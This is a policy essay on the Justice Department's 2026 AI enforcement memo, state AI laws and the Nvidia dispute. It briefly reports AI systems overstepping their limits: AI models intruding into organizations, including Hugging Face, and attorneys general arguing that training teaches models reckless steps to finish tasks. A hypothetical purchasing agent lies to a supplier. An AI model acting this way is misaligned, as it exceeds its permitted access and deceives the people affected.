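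The department has had less success in Minnesota, which banned AI "nudification" tools that turn ordinary photos into realistic nude images. Only one state lawmaker voted against the ban, which took effect on 1 August and carries fines of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in late July on free speech grounds, and the department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department argued that the ban went much further than federal law and could stifle AI.

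On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban while the case continues (Klasfeld 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he refused mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling does not settle whether the ban is constitutional, and xAI has appealed. Its free speech argument is not frivolous, since some civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, also thought parts of the law went too far.

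Trump's order has not deterred states much. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly passing AI laws six months after the order. Manatt considers the federal government's legal theories powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in practice. One of them, that state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily, became harder to argue successfully in 2023. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a similar challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

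The administration can reasonably say that a national technology needs national rules, and in March 2026 it published a framework for federal AI legislation, which Congress has not passed. If the department's challenges to state laws succeeded before Congress acted, companies would face less state regulation and no new federal rules, leaving only existing law and voluntary promises such as the Accord.

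### Whether the memo makes enforcement predictable

Woodward promised predictability when the Department of Justice announced the guidance, and that promise has some basis. Companies can now read many of the questions a prosecutor may ask, without having to apply for a license, file reports or buy a particular product. A general standard also adapts more easily than a detailed rule. A rule written for chatbots in 2023 might have required companies to save conversations but not the orders an AI agent places.

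However, a company can know the questions without knowing which answers would be enough. The furniture maker cannot tell whether a prosecutor would consider one year of logs enough for an agent that spends $180,000 overnight, whereas a developer in New York will be able to tell whether it reported an incident within 72 hours.

The task force's freedom to revise the guidance makes this harder. A company might choose its controls in 2026 and have to defend them in 2029 to a prosecutor who is used to a stricter version. The prosecutor should judge the company by what it could reasonably have known in 2026. The department could help by publishing its reasons when it declines to charge a company over AI misconduct, including which controls it found adequate. Companies would probably learn more from a few real decisions than from another set of sample questions.

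### Whether guidance becomes regulation in practice

Companies may treat the memo as binding anyway. The day after it came out, *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026), in the trade publication Compliance Week, presented it as a standard for corporate programs. Hui Chen, a former Justice Department compliance expert, had said in April that whenever the department announces a corporate enforcement policy, the compliance industry tells companies they must meet the department's expectations or face the consequences (*Shifts At DOJ Alter Corporate Self-Disclosure Calculus*, 2026).

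The memo's effect can spread through contracts. A hospital's lawyers might read it and ask every software vendor to prove that an outsider can reconstruct what its AI did. A vendor would then have to build better logs to keep the customer, even though no law requires them and prosecutors are unaware of the vendor.

If this amounts to regulation, it lacks some of the usual safeguards. An agency issuing a binding rule normally has to publish a draft, consider public comments and defend the rule in court if someone challenges it. The department did not have to do any of this for its nine-page memo.

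The pressure on most companies should be fairly weak, though. Federal courts have sentenced an average of only about 165 organizations a year since the early 1990s. Suppose the furniture maker has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of facing a federal criminal case, and better AI controls would save it $4 million in penalties if that happened. On average, the controls would save it $400 a year. For a hospital with a 1 in 100 chance, the figure would be $40,000.

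These numbers are invented, and they leave out other benefits of good controls, such as catching an agent that orders too much oak. But they suggest the memo should influence hospitals, banks and defense contractors much more than furniture makers. A small company that spends $200,000 a year on AI compliance because of the memo is probably overspending on the advice of someone who sells compliance services.

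### Gaps that only advance rules could fill

Many state officials think enforcing existing law is not enough. On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). They want expert federal oversight of safety testing, a government-led response to incidents, with findings made public, and safety decisions made by experienced people who are not under pressure to maximize profit. They also want states to keep their power to oversee the industry.

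The attorneys general argue that the recent intrusions were foreseeable. Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal and penalizes failed attempts. This can teach a model to take reckless steps to finish a task, and the attorneys general claim that the industry has known about such behavior for years. If so, a requirement to test models more securely might have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, whereas prosecutors can only respond to it.

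Minnesota's ban illustrates a different problem, harm that spreads faster than anyone can prosecute it. Judge Frank's order cites a study of a social media site's image-editing tool. In 11 days, the tool produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images, roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 of children.

The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. At 190 images a minute, the tool could produce almost 550,000 more in that time. Minnesota instead targeted the tools. In Judge Frank's words, the state had decided that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough".

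A general regulator could also learn about problems earlier. Prosecutors usually hear about misconduct from a victim, a whistleblower or the company itself, but two of the organizations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. A rule requiring developers to report such incidents would not depend on the victim noticing or the developer volunteering.

Supporters of Blanche's approach can point to how much state officials are doing with old laws. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined a coalition that says OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a Georgetown University law professor, agrees that such flexible laws are a sensible basis for investigations. But he told an August conference that it would be a mistake to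 conclude that "we don't need more specific updated AI regulatory laws", MLex reports.

Rules written in advance can also be badly designed. Colorado repealed its law before the law had protected anyone from discrimination. A poor federal rule could be harder to fix than a poor memo, because Congress might take years to amend it.

The case for advance rules seems strongest for dangerous tests at AI laboratories and for products that can harm thousands of people within hours. It is weaker for a purchasing agent that lies to a timber mill about a rival offer, since the mill can sue and its losses are limited.

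### Unequal treatment and the Nvidia dispute

Some critics worry more about who enforces the law than about gaps in it. Radical Compliance's *The New FCPA Era Arrives* criticized a 2025 memo by Blanche on foreign bribery as ambiguous and suggested that the ambiguity was intentional, since vague priorities let officials choose targets as they and Trump see fit. The AI memo is open to the same criticism because prosecutors decide what counts as a "reasonable" control.

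Andrew Weissmann made a more specific accusation on 4 December, the day after the memo came out. Weissmann, a frequent critic of the Trump administration, once led the Justice Department's Fraud Section, which published the first ECCP. He wrote on Substack that the department was "plainly NOT applying" its new guidance to the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it had forgotten to add an exception for "when you are a friend of the President".

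The dispute began in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that the board said his return posed no national security risk, citing input from the US government.

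Nvidia also announced that it was hiring a chief compliance officer. Weissmann called this "the biggest red flag" because it implied that one of the world's largest companies had never had one (Raw Story's *'Insane': Ex-prosecutor appalled by DOJ's blind eye to 'biggest red flag'* (2026)). Weissmann later said that Nvidia had never had a chief security officer either.

At a press conference on 24 November, Blanche would not say whether the department had opened an investigation, but said there was no reason to call Nvidia "anything but a good corporate citizen". Weissmann objected that nobody could know this before Nvidia had investigated itself.

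Huang testified to the Senate on 3 December, the day Blanche issued the memo. Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Huang also testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported.

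Weissmann's evidence does not show that the department has exempted Nvidia from the guidance. One day was too short to see how prosecutors would apply it. The department often keeps investigations secret, so the lack of a known one proves little. The memo tells prosecutors how to judge a compliance program during an investigation, but does not tell them to investigate every company with a weak one. A company without a chief compliance officer may still have compliance staff who report to its general counsel.

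Even so, Blanche's remark was unwise. If prosecutors investigate Nvidia, they will have to assess its compliance program after the Attorney General has publicly vouched for the company. The ECCP directs them to ask whether compliance staff have enough seniority and independence, and Nvidia's vacancy would normally raise concern. Other companies may also question whether prosecutors would give them the same benefit of the doubt.

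Courts offer little help with this kind of complaint. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), the Supreme Court said that a private citizen has no legally recognized interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else, so a competitor could not force an investigation of Nvidia. A company that was charged could claim selective prosecution, but under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) it would need to show that prosecutors did not charge others in a similar position and that they acted for a forbidden reason, such as race or religion.

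General regulators can show favoritism too. But if a statute requires every large developer to report incidents within 72 hours, outsiders can at least notice when one misses the deadline and the regulator does nothing. Favoritism is much harder to see in a decision about whether a company's controls were reasonable.

### What the next Congress may do

Some Republicans as well as Democrats oppose the administration's hands-off policy. In late 2025, a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia urged Congress not to block state AI laws, warning of "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated (Insurance Journal, *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*, 2025). Earlier that year, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip Trump's budget bill of a ban on enforcing such laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta prefer a single national standard.

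The Accord was partly a response to the safety failures of 2026. Its six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump's adviser David Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies accepting responsibility for AI safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start". The one-page Accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so the signatories have not ruled out stricter rules.

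Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress in November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counts 256 House seats for Democrats to 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. Candidates from both parties campaigned on concerns about AI, including job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

Investigating is the easiest step for the new Congress because its committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. WilmerHale expects them to examine how companies test and monitor their models, how the Commerce Department approves chip exports, and companies' financial ties to the administration. They could also ask the Justice Department how it applies the memo and whether it treats Nvidia like other companies. WilmerHale advises companies to check that any voluntary commitments match what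 they tell Congress and regulators, which is good advice for anyone who signed the Accord.

Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least a few Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house. Based on WilmerHale's count, that would require 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate if every member voted and every Democrat supported the override.

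Existing bipartisan proposals offer a starting point. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a House draft released in June 2026 would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, but would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. This is a plausible compromise because it would give companies one set of rules and the public some federal protection. The state attorneys general would probably oppose the three-year bar, which could affect the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

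A bill introduced in July in response to the Hugging Face intrusion would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Such a law would make Homeland Security, rather than the Justice Department, something closer to a general regulator for the most dangerous systems.
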